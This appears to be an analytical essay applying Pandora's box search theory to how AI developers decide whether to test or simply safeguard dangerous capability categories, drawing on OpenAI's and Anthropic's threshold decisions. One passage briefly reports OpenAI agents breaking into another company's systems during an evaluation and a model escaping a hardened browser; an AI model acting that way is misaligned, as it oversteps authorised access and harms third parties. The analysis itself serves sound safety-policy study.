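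OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but gave it the rating because earlier models were already close to the threshold and several small improvements could together move a model past it. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusals of suspicious requests and a system that flagged possible misuse for expert review. In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI tested the agent, found it comparable to o3 and left it below High.

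**GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026.** OpenAI had judged the preceding coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, very capable in cybersecurity but below High. It could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High, though it again had no definitive evidence that it did. *Model Evaluation*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model was strong on well-defined tasks, such as spotting badly configured systems, but completed none of the firm's longer attack scenarios. Because of the High rating, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and installed monitors that send suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* predicts that these measures will affect a very small share of traffic.

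**GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026.** In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical, the level above High, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, after a few days of internal evaluations and advice from experts, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company immediately introduced isolated test environments and monitoring of all work in which Astra acts on its own, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary.

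More tests settled the question. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then watched it break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September OpenAI designated the model Critical (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026) and at first restricted its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release in the meantime. A two-week halt in some training was caused by a separate incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation.

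### Where the formula fits these decisions

None of the four cases is an example of safeguarding a category without testing it. The formula still applies because a developer can use it again after each test, with the updated probability as p and the cost of the next test as c. That cost tends to rise. Anthropic, for example, describes evaluations that can show a model is above a threshold as much harder and more complex than those that can show it is below, because they usually involve trials with people. A developer can run the cheaper tests first and, if they fail to clear the model, add the safeguard instead of paying to prove that the danger is real. If p is 0.5 after the early tests and the safeguard costs 10, adding the safeguard is better than running any further test that costs more than 5.

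The burden of the safeguards may also explain why OpenAI settled the question for Astra but not for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it still described in September 2026 as a model it had "treated as" High. Rerouting a small share of GPT-5.3-Codex traffic disrupts little, so OpenAI had little to gain from learning that it was unnecessary. Restricting access to Astra and delaying its development were much larger burdens. OpenAI does not give this as its reason, and it would have wanted to know more about a model as strong as Astra anyway.

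Anthropic's decision differs from the formula in its timing. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to prepare stronger protections for its next and most advanced model, whether or not it had established by then that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before they were needed and expected to learn by using them. By the time it had results for Claude Opus 4, the company had already spent much of the safeguard cost and could not recover it, whatever the results were. Only the remaining cost belongs in the formula. If 8 of the 10 has been spent, s is 2, and a test that costs 2 cannot save more than it costs.

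Anthropic also kept open a fourth option, which the formula leaves out. It released the model with the protections on, continued to evaluate it, and said it might remove them if the model proved to be below the threshold. Testing after release avoids the delay. Suppose a decisive test costs 2 in labour and 8 in delay to the release. The total of 10 is above the limit of 9, so the test is not worth running before release. Now suppose the developer releases the model with the safeguard and finishes the test in the first tenth of the model's time in use. If the safeguard's cost of 10 accumulates evenly over the model's whole time in use and p is 0.5, the average cost is 1 + 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.5, less than the 10 for keeping the safeguard throughout. If 8 of the safeguard's cost goes on building it, the average rises to 11.1, so it is better to keep the safeguard without further testing.

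Chemical weapons are the closest example of a category that was safeguarded without being tested. Anthropic gave priority to biology and ran no chemical evaluations of its own, though it did have analyses by British and American government institutes. It still put some chemical safeguards in place. OpenAI also concentrated on biological evaluations and used them to set a joint rating for biology and chemistry. Both companies avoided a separate set of tests by assuming that biology was the graver danger. OpenAI's approach also uses results in one category to judge another, which the running example rules out.

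### When a developer may skip the test

Under the formula, with a loss of 100, the developer should neither test nor safeguard when the probability is below about 2.2 per cent. Anthropic's policy removes this option for the dangers it covers, because the company must apply the higher protections unless it has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. The purpose of a test is then to show that the model can be exempted from the safeguard, and testing is worthwhile whenever c is below (1 − p)s. In the example, the developer would test at every probability below 80 per cent, however small.

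If p really is 0.01, the developer's average cost is 2.1 under this rule, compared with 1 if it leaves the danger alone. The extra 1.1 is insurance against a wrong estimate of p. A developer that believes p is 0.01 when it is really 0.05 will leave the danger alone, at an average cost of 5. The rule would reduce that cost to 2.5. The rule makes sense if developers tend to be too optimistic about their own models.

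A regulator could soften the rule by excusing a developer from new tests when its model closely resembles an earlier one that proved safe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework. The paper's summary of the legal requirements does not cover whether the Code allows a developer to rely on a similarly safe model instead of new evaluations.

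Whatever the Code provides, the formula requires the evidence from the earlier model to bring p below c/(L − s), which is 0.022 with a loss of 100 and about 0.002 with a loss of 1,000. Similarity alone can easily be too weak for that. GPT-5.2-Codex was below High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI could not say the same of GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together and needed its tests to discover that only one of them was close to the threshold. An exemption would be safer for a small update than for a new model, and safer if the earlier model had been far below the threshold.

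### Evidence for outsiders and for the next release

Critics can object that a precautionary rating protects one release but leaves everyone else unsure whether the danger exists, so the next release starts with the same uncertainty. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same High rating in biology as ChatGPT agent, again without definitive evidence. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could simply say that it was treating the model as High in biology like other recent models.

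The ratings are also easy to misread. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits" High in cybersecurity. But OpenAI said in its announcement that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. A reader of the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one the company treated as if it had.

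Outsiders also cannot easily check the safeguards meant to make up for the missing proof. The review *ChatGPT Agent* criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had put the security controls for a High model in place, and adds that nobody outside the company could disprove a claim that it had. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, and all scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Without a defined risk tolerance, an outsider cannot tell whether a safeguard is excessive or too weak.

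The reply is that a developer should not leave people exposed while it waits for proof. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence, for its detailed report and for its use of outside testers. The companies did publish evidence, and Astra shows that tests can settle the question within weeks of a precautionary rating.

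This answers the objection that precaution leaves no evidence, but the developer still has less incentive to finish testing. Once the safeguard is in place, proof that the danger is real would not change what the developer does about this release. A finding of no danger would save it only the running cost of the safeguard, though the public might value either finding.

Doval's model ends with a single choice, so it gives a result no value after that choice. Suppose instead that one test result holds for N releases, each with the same p, L and s. The developer pays c once and uses the result N times, so it can replace c in the formula with c/N:

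| Releases that use the result | Test pays at a cost of 2 if p is between | Test pays at a cost of 9 if p is between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 and 0.80 | no probability |
| 2 | 0.011 and 0.90 | 0.05 and 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.006 and 0.95 | 0.025 and 0.775 |

A test that costs 9 is never worthwhile for one release, but with four releases it is worthwhile across three quarters of the range of probabilities.

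The calculation overstates how much later uses add to the value of a test when p is high, because AI models usually become more capable. When p is low, the developer would not add the safeguard without testing, so the useful result is a finding that the danger is present, which will probably hold for the next model too. A developer facing a high p would add the safeguard anyway, so a test can save money only by finding no danger, and that finding is more likely to be out of date by the next release. If the next model's chance of being dangerous has risen above s/L, here 0.1, a developer that does not test again should add the safeguard despite the earlier result.

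An earlier result can keep some value even when it no longer settles the question, as Anthropic's trial shows. The company had run the trial on Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose ratio was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated scoring. This gave it a baseline for comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, at 1.70, and Claude Opus 4, at 2.53. Anthropic had also decided to prepare ASL-3 early partly because it had seen improvements in Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tasks related to biological weapons.

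A developer that pays the full cost of a test has little reason to consider the result's value to competitors or the public. If four developers each planned one release and the same result applied to all of them, a test that costs 9 would save them up to 36 in total, but no single developer would gain from buying it. In practice, a result for one company's model gives only limited information about another's. Companies can more easily share the test itself. Anthropic reports that major laboratories share a set of virology questions through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This saves each laboratory the expense of writing its own questions, but each still has to run them on its own models.

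## Order and stopping when any category may be left untested

When only one category is untested, that category's backup value and reservation value determine what the team should do. When two or more are untested, the option of choosing a category without testing it also affects which test should come first. Doval showed this with the example that the running example is based on.

### Testing the weaker category first

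Suppose the team is considering only cyber misuse (A) and manipulation (B), with a fallback of 0. Under mandatory testing it should start with A, which has the higher reservation value. Under optional testing it should start with B:

| Plan | Average under mandatory testing | Average under optional testing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A untested | not allowed | 2.5 |
| Test A first | 2.5625 | 2.5625 |
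| Test B first | 2.5 | 2.625 |

If B shows 0, the team chooses A untested and gets 2.5 on average. If B shows 3, the team tests A, as it would under mandatory testing, and gets 3.25 after the fee for testing A. The overall average is −0.25 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 3.25 = 2.625.

The team always ends up with the better of the two categories in either testing order, so the orders differ only in fees. If the team starts with A, it saves B's fee a quarter of the time, when A's test shows 5. If it starts with B, it saves A's fee half the time, when B's test shows 0, but only if testing is optional.

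Once the team tests a category, it can no longer choose it untested. That option is valuable for A, which always averts some harm, and nearly worthless for B, which averts nothing half the time. It is therefore better to test B first and leave A untested until the result is in. Doval proves a general version of this. The team has reason to delay testing the category with the highest reservation value only if it might later use that category untested or depart from Weitzman's order again.

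A team that looked at each category separately would miss this. With a fallback of 0, A and B are each better left untested when considered alone. The team would conclude that no test was worthwhile and take A untested for a value of 2.5, but testing B first is better by 0.125, which is half the cost of a test.

Doval gives two conditions that must hold before a team stops and chooses a category untested. The category's mean must be at least as high as the reservation value of every other untested category, and its backup value must be at least as high as the fallback and every other untested category's mean. With only A and B left, A meets both the first condition (2.5 against 2.5) and the second (2 against 1.5), yet testing B is still better than choosing A untested. Meeting both conditions is therefore not enough to justify choosing a category untested.

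### When the next test depends on the last result

With biological misuse (C) added, A fails the first condition, because C's reservation value of 5 is well above A's mean. The team should test something, and the best first test is C:

| First step, followed by the best continuation | Average under optional testing |
|---|---|
| Test C | 2.753 |
| Test B | 2.731 |
| Test A | 2.698 |
| Choose A untested | 2.5 |

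If C shows 10, the team stops. If C shows 0, it is back in the problem with only A and B, so it tests B next, for an average of 2.625. If C shows 1.75, it should test A next, and then B unless A shows 5. That gives 2.656, whereas testing B next would give 2.625. The value of the whole policy is

−0.25 + 0.05 × 10 + (17/60) × 2.656 + (2/3) × 2.625 ≈ 2.753

The best policy under mandatory testing yields 2.711. No fixed list of tests can reproduce the better policy, because C's result determines whether A or B comes next.

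The two orders compare differently after a result of 1.75 because only one of them uses that result. Here C's middle value, m, can vary between 1 and 2. If the team tests B next and sees 0, it chooses A untested, because m is no higher than A's backup value. If it sees 3, it no longer needs m. Testing B next is therefore worth 2.625 whatever m is.

If the team tests A next, m matters when A shows 1 and B then shows 0, which happens one time in eight. The average for this order is

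−0.25 + 0.25 × (1.25 + m/2) + 0.5 × 2.25 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.4375 + m/8

At m = 1.5, the value in Doval's published example, this comes to exactly 2.625, so the two orders tie. At m = 1.75, it comes to 2.656, and testing A next is strictly better.

The best order can depend on earlier results even when every option has only two possible values. Chawla, Christou and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Pricing Pandora's Boxes*. Option A is worth 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing, and costs 0.1 to inspect. Option B is worth 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing, and costs 0.25 to inspect. Option C is free to inspect and is worth 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. If C turns out to be worth 0, the searcher should inspect A next, which gives an expected value after inspection costs of 0.525, compared with 0.4375 for inspecting B next. If C is worth 0.5, she should inspect B next,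 which gives about 0.644, compared with 0.619 for A.

In the running example, optional testing never changes which category the team finally chooses. Under both rules the team ends with the one that averts the most harm. The whole gain of 0.042 comes from running fewer tests, a sixth of a test fewer on average. But it does not reduce testing in every category:

| Risk category | Chance of a test under mandatory testing | Chance of a test under optional testing |
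|---|---|---|
| C, biological misuse | 100% | 100% |
| A, cyber misuse | 95% | 62% |
| B, manipulation | 71% | 88% |
| Average number of tests | 2.66 | 2.50 |

The team chooses A without testing it a third of the time, and it tests B more often than it would if tests were required. A regulator who required a test before any safeguard programme would therefore learn more from this team about cyber misuse and less about manipulation. The requirement would cost the team only about a sixth of the price of one test.

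### Why one number per category is not enough

Doval shows that no index rule like Weitzman's can be optimal under optional testing, even with a single category.

No pair of fixed numbers, one for testing A and one for choosing it untested, can always identify the better action by which number is higher. When the fallback is below 2, the team should choose A untested, so the number for that action would have to be at least as high as the number for testing. When the fallback is between 2 and 4, the team should test A, so the number for testing would have to be at least as high as the other. Since neither number can change with the fallback, the two would have to be equal, and the team would always be indifferent between the two actions. But at a fallback of 0, testing A is worse by the full fee.

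One might hope to get round this by giving each category its two cutoffs and comparing those with the fallback. This works for one category but fails for two, as another of Doval's examples shows. Take category D and pair it first with E, then with F. E and F have identical cutoffs:

| Category | Harm averted, with probabilities | Test cost | Mean | Backup value | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
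| D | 0 (0.1), 2 (0.2), 10 (0.7) | 1 | 7.4 | 4.67 | 8.57 |
| E | 0 (0.3), 2 (0.2), 10 (0.5) | 1 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| F | 0 (5/19), 9 (14/19) | 14/19 | 6.63 | 2.8 | 8 |

Between D and E, the team should test E first, which yields 7.70, against 7.62 for testing D first. Between D and F, it should test D first, which yields 7.99, against 7.84 for testing F first. In every case the team runs one test and, if the result is poor, takes the other category untested. Testing D first is more attractive when the other category is F, because F has a higher mean than E and is therefore a better fallback. The cutoffs do not capture this difference.

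Without an index, the team can still work backwards. The equation from mandatory testing needs one extra term, for choosing the untested category with the highest mean μᵢ:

V(S, y) = max{ y, max over i in S of μᵢ, max over i in S of ( −cᵢ + E[V(S without i, max(y, Xᵢ))] ) }

As before, S is the set of untested categories and y is the fallback. With ten categories and three possible results for each, there are 1,024 possible sets S and at most 31 possible values of y. That makes fewer than 32,000 combinations, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. Each additional category doubles the number of sets, so forty categories would have about a trillion.

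### Where Weitzman's order survives

Doval identifies conditions under which the team can keep Weitzman's order. For every pair of categories, considered as if they were the only two available and there were no fallback, testing the one with the higher reservation value first must be at least as good as choosing it untested or testing the other first. The team should then test in Weitzman's order throughout and follow his stopping rule, with one exception. When only one category remains and the fallback is no higher than that category's backup value, the team should choose that category untested.

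Several simpler conditions guarantee this. One is that, of any two categories, the one with the higher reservation value has the lower backup value, so the interval between its two cutoffs contains the other's interval. Testing the category with the highest reservation value then gives up nothing useful, because it is the worst one to keep untested as a fallback. This holds, for example, when all tests cost the same and each category's results are a mean-preserving spread of the next one's (more dispersed around the same average).

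In the running example, C's interval (0.375 to 5) contains both A's (2 to 4) and B's (0.5 to 2.5). A and B are the pair whose order changes. A's interval does not contain B's, because A is better both to test and to hold in reserve.

Weitzman's order also still applies when all tests cost the same and the results have the same symmetric distribution around different means, provided the means are not too far apart. For any two categories, either the higher mean must not exceed the other category's reservation value, or the backup value of the category with the higher mean must not exceed the other category's mean. A developer could plausibly meet this condition if it had little reason to think uncertainty differed between categories. Rare but severe dangers, such as C, do not meet it because their results are far from symmetric.

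Doval also solves the cases where the order changes, provided that each test has either a high or a low result and that the cost and the low value are the same for every category. Suppose each test costs 0.25. One safeguard averts 4 with probability 0.75, and another averts 6 with probability 0.1; both otherwise avert nothing. Their reservation values are about 3.67 and 3.5, so Weitzman's rule is to start with the first safeguard, which is more likely to succeed.

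Under optional testing, the team should test the long shot first. If it works, the team uses it and averts 6. Otherwise, the team uses the likelier safeguard untested. This plan has an expected net value of 3.05, compared with 2.90 for testing the likelier safeguard first and 3.00 for choosing it with no test at all. Both testing orders use exactly one test, so their fees are equal. Their results differ only when both safeguards would work, which happens 7.5 per cent of the time. In that case, testing the long shot first averts 6 instead of 4.

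Doval calls such options stretch boxes, after the term for a university an applicant would love to attend but probably won't get into. When there are more such categories, a team that departs from Weitzman's order never goes back to test the category with the highest reservation value. It uses that category's mean as its fallback and tests the others in Weitzman's order.

### One reserve category and one change of order

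Beyhaghi and Cai, in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection: Optimal Structure and a PTAS* (2023), proved that some optimal policy uses at most two orders and switches between them at most once, although the best policy could in principle have needed a different order after every history of results. Fu, Li and Liu, in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022), independently proved an equivalent result. Both teams built on 2008 work on wireless channels by Guha and colleagues, who showed that an optimal policy needs only one option that the searcher might ever take uninspected.

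The policy starts with a fixed list of categories, ending with the reserve. The team tests the categories in order as long as the results stay low. If it reaches the reserve without seeing a high enough result, it chooses the reserve untested. If its fallback rises above a threshold before then, it no longer considers choosing anything untested and follows Weitzman's rule for the remaining categories, including the reserve.

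For the running example the list is C, B, A, with A as the reserve. The threshold is 1.5 before the test of B and 2 before the choice of A:

| Results so far | Fallback and threshold | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| C shows 0 | 0, below 1.5 | Test B |
| C shows 0, B shows 0 | 0, below 2 | Choose A untested |
| C shows 0, B shows 3 | 3, above 2 | Switch: test A and take the better of A and B |
| C shows 1.75 | 1.75, above 1.5 | Switch: test A, then B unless A shows 5 |
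| C shows 10 | 10, above 1.5 | Switch: stop at once, since 10 exceeds both reservation values |

To find a threshold, Beyhaghi and Cai compare two policies for the remaining categories, the best policy with a fallback of 0 and Weitzman's rule with a higher fallback. The threshold is the higher fallback at which the two policies are worth the same. For A and B, the first policy is worth 2.625 and Weitzman's rule is worth 2.4375 plus an eighth of the fallback, so the threshold is 1.5. The same calculation produced the tie in Doval's example. When only A remains, the threshold is its backup value.

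Below the threshold, a higher fallback does not help the team. If the team started with a guaranteed 1 instead of 0, the best policy would still yield 2.753, because the team would choose A untested whenever it might otherwise have used the 1. The same is true for any starting fallback up to 1.5. Above 1.5, the policy's value begins to rise, and the option of skipping a test adds no value.

Doval had already proved part of this, showing that once the fallback is at least as high as the backup value of every untested category, Weitzman's rule is optimal from then on. That condition is sufficient but stricter than it needs to be. After C shows 1.75, the team should already follow Weitzman's rule, even though the fallback is still below A's backup value of 2. The threshold is lower because B gives the team something better to do than choose A at once.

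The two-phase structure makes it fairly easy for a developer to write down a result-dependent policy in advance. The plan needs a list, a named reserve and a threshold for each step. An outsider could check afterwards whether the developer followed it. The reserve would normally be a category where the safeguard is useful even if the danger proves modest.

### How hard the best list is to find

The two-phase result describes the form of an optimal policy but not which list the team should use. Fu and colleagues proved that finding an optimal policy is NP-hard. A method whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the number of categories could also be used to quickly solve a large family of problems with no known fast method.

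The difficulty appears even with three possible results per category. In the cases Fu and colleagues constructed, each option is worth 0, 1/2 or 1, the mean is always below 1/2, and the reservation value is always at least 1/2. The best policy is then obvious except for the list. The searcher stops if she finds 1, switches to Weitzman's rule if she finds 1/2, and takes the last option uninspected if all the others are worth 0.

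Only the order remains to be chosen, but finding the best order is NP-hard. In the proof, one option has both a high inspection cost and a high reservation value. Leaving it until last may avoid its inspection cost, but inspecting it early may end the search. The proof sets the numbers so that the best order divides the other options into two groups that solve the Partition problem, a known NP-hard problem that asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

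If every option is worth either 0 or the same fixed amount, the problem can be solved efficiently. A pass-or-fail test comes close to this case, but only if success is worth the same in every category.

Checking a proposed list is much easier than finding one, because the team can quickly compute the thresholds from the list and then the value of the policy from the thresholds. Beyhaghi and Cai conclude that the problem is NP-complete. This means that it is NP-hard, but anyone who has a policy worth at least a given amount can prove it with a short calculation. Before their work, researchers could not rule out that the problem was even harder.

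All of this would matter mainly for a developer that split its risks into dozens of narrower dangers, each with its own test. A developer with half a dozen categories can simply work backwards.

For such cases both papers give a *polynomial-time approximation scheme*, a method that gets within any chosen percentage of the optimum. It rounds the possible values to a small number of levels and then searches over policies for the simplified problem. For a fixed percentage, the running time grows as a power of the number of categories, but the exponent rises as the permitted error shrinks. The schemes establish what is possible in theory, but a testing team would probably prefer something simpler.

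### Simple rules that come close

The simplest safe approach is to use the better of two plans: follow Weitzman's rule as if testing were mandatory, or choose the category with the highest mean and test nothing. Fu and colleagues note that this always achieves at least half of the optimal value. The best policy's value has two parts. One comes from the times when it ends with a tested category, minus all the policy's testing fees, and Weitzman's rule yields at least that much. The other comes from the times when it chooses an untested category, and this part cannot exceed the highest mean. The two plans together are therefore worth at least as much as the optimum, so the better one is worth at least half.

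Beyhaghi and Kleinberg studied a larger set of plans, which they call *committing policies*. Before any testing, the team names at most one category that it may choose untested and promises never to test it. It may choose the others only after testing them. The named category then works like a guaranteed fallback equal to its mean, and Weitzman's rule handles the rest. With n categories there are n + 1 such plans, since the team may also name none, and it picks the best. In the running example the four plans yield:

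| Category that the team may choose only untested | Average harm averted, net of test costs |
|---|---|
| None | 2.711 |
| A, cyber misuse | 2.625 |
| C, biological misuse | 2.563 |
| B, manipulation | 2.524 |

The best committing policy here is Weitzman's original rule, which achieves about 98.5 per cent of the optimal 2.753. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg proved that the best committing policy always achieves at least 63 per cent of the optimum. Guha and colleagues had already proved a lower bound of 80 per cent for options with finitely many possible values, and Beyhaghi and Cai extended it to all distributions.

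Nobody can improve on 80 per cent for these plans, as a small example illustrates. Suppose one category averts 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, and its test costs 0.5. A second category averts 1 or 0 with equal probability, and its test is free. The best policy tests the second category first. If the result is 0, it takes the first category untested, for an average of 1. If the result is 1, it tests the first category, for an average of 1.49. The policy's overall average is 1.245.

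A committing policy must decide what to do with the long shot before it sees the free result. The best such policy yields only 1, about 80.3 per cent of the optimum, and the ratio approaches exactly 80 per cent as the long shot becomes rarer and proportionately larger. This loss arises when a rare, severe danger has an expensive test and another category has a cheap one, which is a plausible combination for AI models. A team in this position should at least run the cheap test before it commits.

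The team can also estimate how much a simple rule might lose without finding the best policy. *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection* (Scully and Doval, 2024) proves a bound on the best policy's performance, stated for costs, that also applies to benefits with the signs reversed. To calculate it for benefits, the team raises any result below a category's backup value to that backup value, lowers any result above the category's reservation value to that reservation value, and treats all tests as free. The average of the highest adjusted result is at least as large as what any real policy can achieve.

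In the running example, A becomes 2 or 4, B becomes 0.5 or 2.5, and C becomes 0.375, 1.75 or 5. On average, the highest of the three is 2.803. No policy reaches this value, because that would in effect require testing a category and then choosing it as if it were untested. Weitzman's rule yields 2.711, so it is at most 0.092 below the optimum, and a team could stop looking for a better policy at that point. The actual gap is 0.042.

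Scully and Doval's own method, *local hedging*, uses a weighted coin toss for each option instead of comparing n + 1 plans. The toss determines whether the searcher must inspect that option before choosing it or will never inspect it. She then follows Weitzman's rule. The coin's weight depends only on the option's inspection cost c, mean μ and reservation price u. The reservation price is the counterpart of the reservation value when the aim is to minimize cost.

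Suppose a developer has already decided to add a safeguard and wants the cheapest supplier. Each supplier's true cost is 2 or 10 with equal probability, and finding out costs 1. The mean is 6 and the reservation price is 4. The probability of the "must inspect" label is

p = (μ − u) / (μ − u + cu/μ) = 2 / (2 + 4/6) = 0.75

This balances the risk of missing a cheap supplier because of a "never inspect" label against the risk of paying for an unnecessary inspection. With these numbers, the average total cost is at most 12.5 per cent above the minimum. For any non-negative costs, it is at most a third above the minimum.

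The guarantee of one third does not apply to the running example, which maximises harm averted. When the aim is to maximise a benefit, Scully and Doval find that their method guarantees only half the optimum. That is no better than tossing one coin to decide whether to inspect nothing or to always inspect an option before choosing it. The proof for costs relies on the reservation price being at least the inspection cost. A reservation value has no comparable limit and can be many times the mean, as it is for C.

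Local hedging is more useful when the developer can choose several safeguards at once. Any combination of categories might then be left untested, so the number of committing plans grows quickly, but local hedging still needs only one coin toss per category. Scully and Doval report that a 2024 follow-up paper adapted local hedging to benefits, with a guarantee of 58.2 per cent of the optimum for a broad class of such choices.

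### When a dearer test stops a different one

Chawla and colleagues show that under optional testing, raising the costs of the other tests can make the team less likely to run a given test, although it would seem natural to rely on that test more. This never happens under mandatory testing.

Their paper is about a seller of information, such as a home inspector, who sets a price for a report on each house. They hold the price of one report fixed and raise the prices of all the others. In one version of their example, one house is worth 20 or 0 with equal probability, and nine other houses are each worth 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The report on the first house costs 1.

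If the other nine reports are free, the buyer reads them all. About 61 per cent of the time, she finds at least one house worth 10, and the report on the first house is then worth buying because she has a good alternative if that house is worth nothing. If the other nine reports are unavailable, her best alternative is a random house worth 1 on average, so she takes the first house without a report. Raising the prices of the other reports therefore cuts the chance that she buys this one from 61 per cent to zero.

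The running example behaves in the same way. Suppose the cost of testing for manipulation doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 and nothing else changes. The best policy is now to test C, stop if it shows 10, and otherwise choose A untested, for an average of 2.625. The chance that the team tests for cyber misuse falls from 62 per cent to zero, even though the cost of the cyber test has not changed. Before the increase, the team often had a result of 3 for manipulation, which made it worth testing whether A was better. Now it has no such result, and the mistakes that the cyber test could prevent are not bad enough to justify its cost.

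An outsider who saw only that the team had stopped testing for cyber misuse might suspect that the team had grown complacent about the danger or that the test had become too expensive. The team would resume the test if it were subsidized or, in this example, if the manipulation test returned to its old price.

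## A fixed budget or a release deadline

So far the team could always buy another test for 0.25, so it only had to decide whether the result was worth the fee. When a team has a fixed amount of money, staff or time, each test has to be better than the others it could run instead. For example, the Apollo Research team that is to work inside OpenAI has 24 person-months, so each month it spends on cyber misuse leaves one less for manipulation.

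A *price* is a charge for each test, with no limit on the number of tests, while a *cap* limits the total. The calculations below assume that the developer has already paid for the budget and cannot use it for anything else, so they do not subtract test costs from the harm averted. The team therefore has reason to stop before the budget runs out only if no possible result could change its choice.

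### One test or two

Suppose every test uses the same amount of the budget, and the budget covers one or two of the three tests. The table gives the average harm averted for each first test, assuming that the team continues as well as it can:

| First test | One test, mandatory | One test, optional | Two tests, mandatory | Two tests, optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cyber misuse | **2.5** | 2.625 | **3.0625** | 3.0625 |
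| B, manipulation | 1.5 | 2.75 | 3.0 | **3.1875** |
| C, biological misuse | about 1.0 | **2.875** | 2.928 | 3.1125 |

With one test under mandatory testing, the team tests A, which has the highest mean. Under optional testing, it can already choose A untested, for an average value of 2.5, so a test helps only if it finds something better or shows that A is a poor choice. Testing C gives a one in twenty chance of gaining 7.5, an average gain of 0.375. Testing B gives an even chance of gaining 0.5, an average gain of 0.25. Testing A helps only if the result is 1, when the team would switch to B untested, and the average gain is 0.125.

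With two tests, mandatory testing still starts with A. If A shows 1 or 2, the team should test B next, which has an even chance of showing 3. If A shows 5, B can no longer beat it, so the team tests C instead.

When testing is optional, the team tests B first. If B shows 0, the team keeps A as its backup and tests C, for an average of 2.875. If B shows 3, B replaces A as the backup, so the team gives up nothing by testing A. A has a one in four chance of showing 5, so testing it gives an average of 3.5, compared with 3.35 for testing C. The average across the two cases is 3.1875.

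Under optional testing, the best first test is therefore C with a budget of one and B with a budget of two. With a budget of three, the team can test everything and average about 3.377 in any order. With no cap and a cost of 0.25 per test, the best first test was C under both rules.

Being allowed to leave a category untested matters most when the budget is small. It adds 0.375 with a budget of one test, 0.125 with two and nothing with three.

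### Why the reservation value no longer settles the order

Weitzman's rule can give each category a fixed number because a team that tests B first can still test C later for the same fee. Under a cap, a team that uses its last test on B can never test C, so the value of that test depends on what else is on the list.

In the mandatory case, the best choice for the second and last test depends on the fallback, y. When y is between 1.75 and 3, testing B improves the result by 0.5 × (3 − y) on average, and testing C improves it by 0.05 × (10 − y). These are equal when y is about 2.22, so the team should test B below that point and C above it, and no fixed ranking of the two is right in both cases. Guha (2026), in *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization*, makes the same point about the more general Gittins index, which is not optimal when a fixed amount of testing comes before a single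 choice.

A natural substitute is to run whichever test offers the largest expected improvement per unit of cost. This happens to give the best policy for two mandatory tests. Under optional testing it starts with C and yields 3.1125, because it does not account for how the first result will affect the use of the second test. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) notes that if all tests cost the same, the rule makes the same choices however large that cost is. The paper also cites a proof that the rule can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy when costs differ, because it spends too much on cheap options of little value.

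For a short list, the team can still work backwards. As before, S is the set of untested categories and y the fallback. While the budget allows another test,

V(S, y) = max over i in S of E[V(S without i, max(y, Xᵢ))]

When the budget runs out, V(S, y) equals y if testing is mandatory. If testing is optional, it equals the larger of y and the highest mean among the untested categories. The team doesn't need to record the remaining budget separately, because the untested categories determine it. Ten categories with three results each therefore still give fewer than 32,000 combinations.

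When tests use different amounts of the budget, the team also has to consider which combinations fit. If C's test used as much as A's and B's together, a team with a budget of two units could test either C alone or both A and B. Under optional testing, C alone yields 2.875 and the pair yields 3.0.

It is less clear how hard long lists of tests are to order under a fixed budget or deadline than under a price. Guha and Munagala (2008), in *Sequential Design of Experiments via Linear Programming*, stated that problems of this type are NP-hard even when all tests cost the same and each reveals everything. But Fu, Li and Xu (2018), in *A PTAS for a Class of Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, said the difficulty of the mandatory version with equal costs was unknown, and Guha's 2026 paper treats the equal-cost case of its own problem as open. The later papers specify their problems more precisely, so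 it is safer to treat only the unequal-cost case as settled.

Fu, Li and Xu gave a polynomial-time approximation scheme for the mandatory version. They also used earlier work to show that a set of tests chosen in advance can achieve at least 63 per cent of what the best adaptive policy achieves. In the running example, the best fixed pair, A and B, yields 3.0, or 98 per cent of the optimum.

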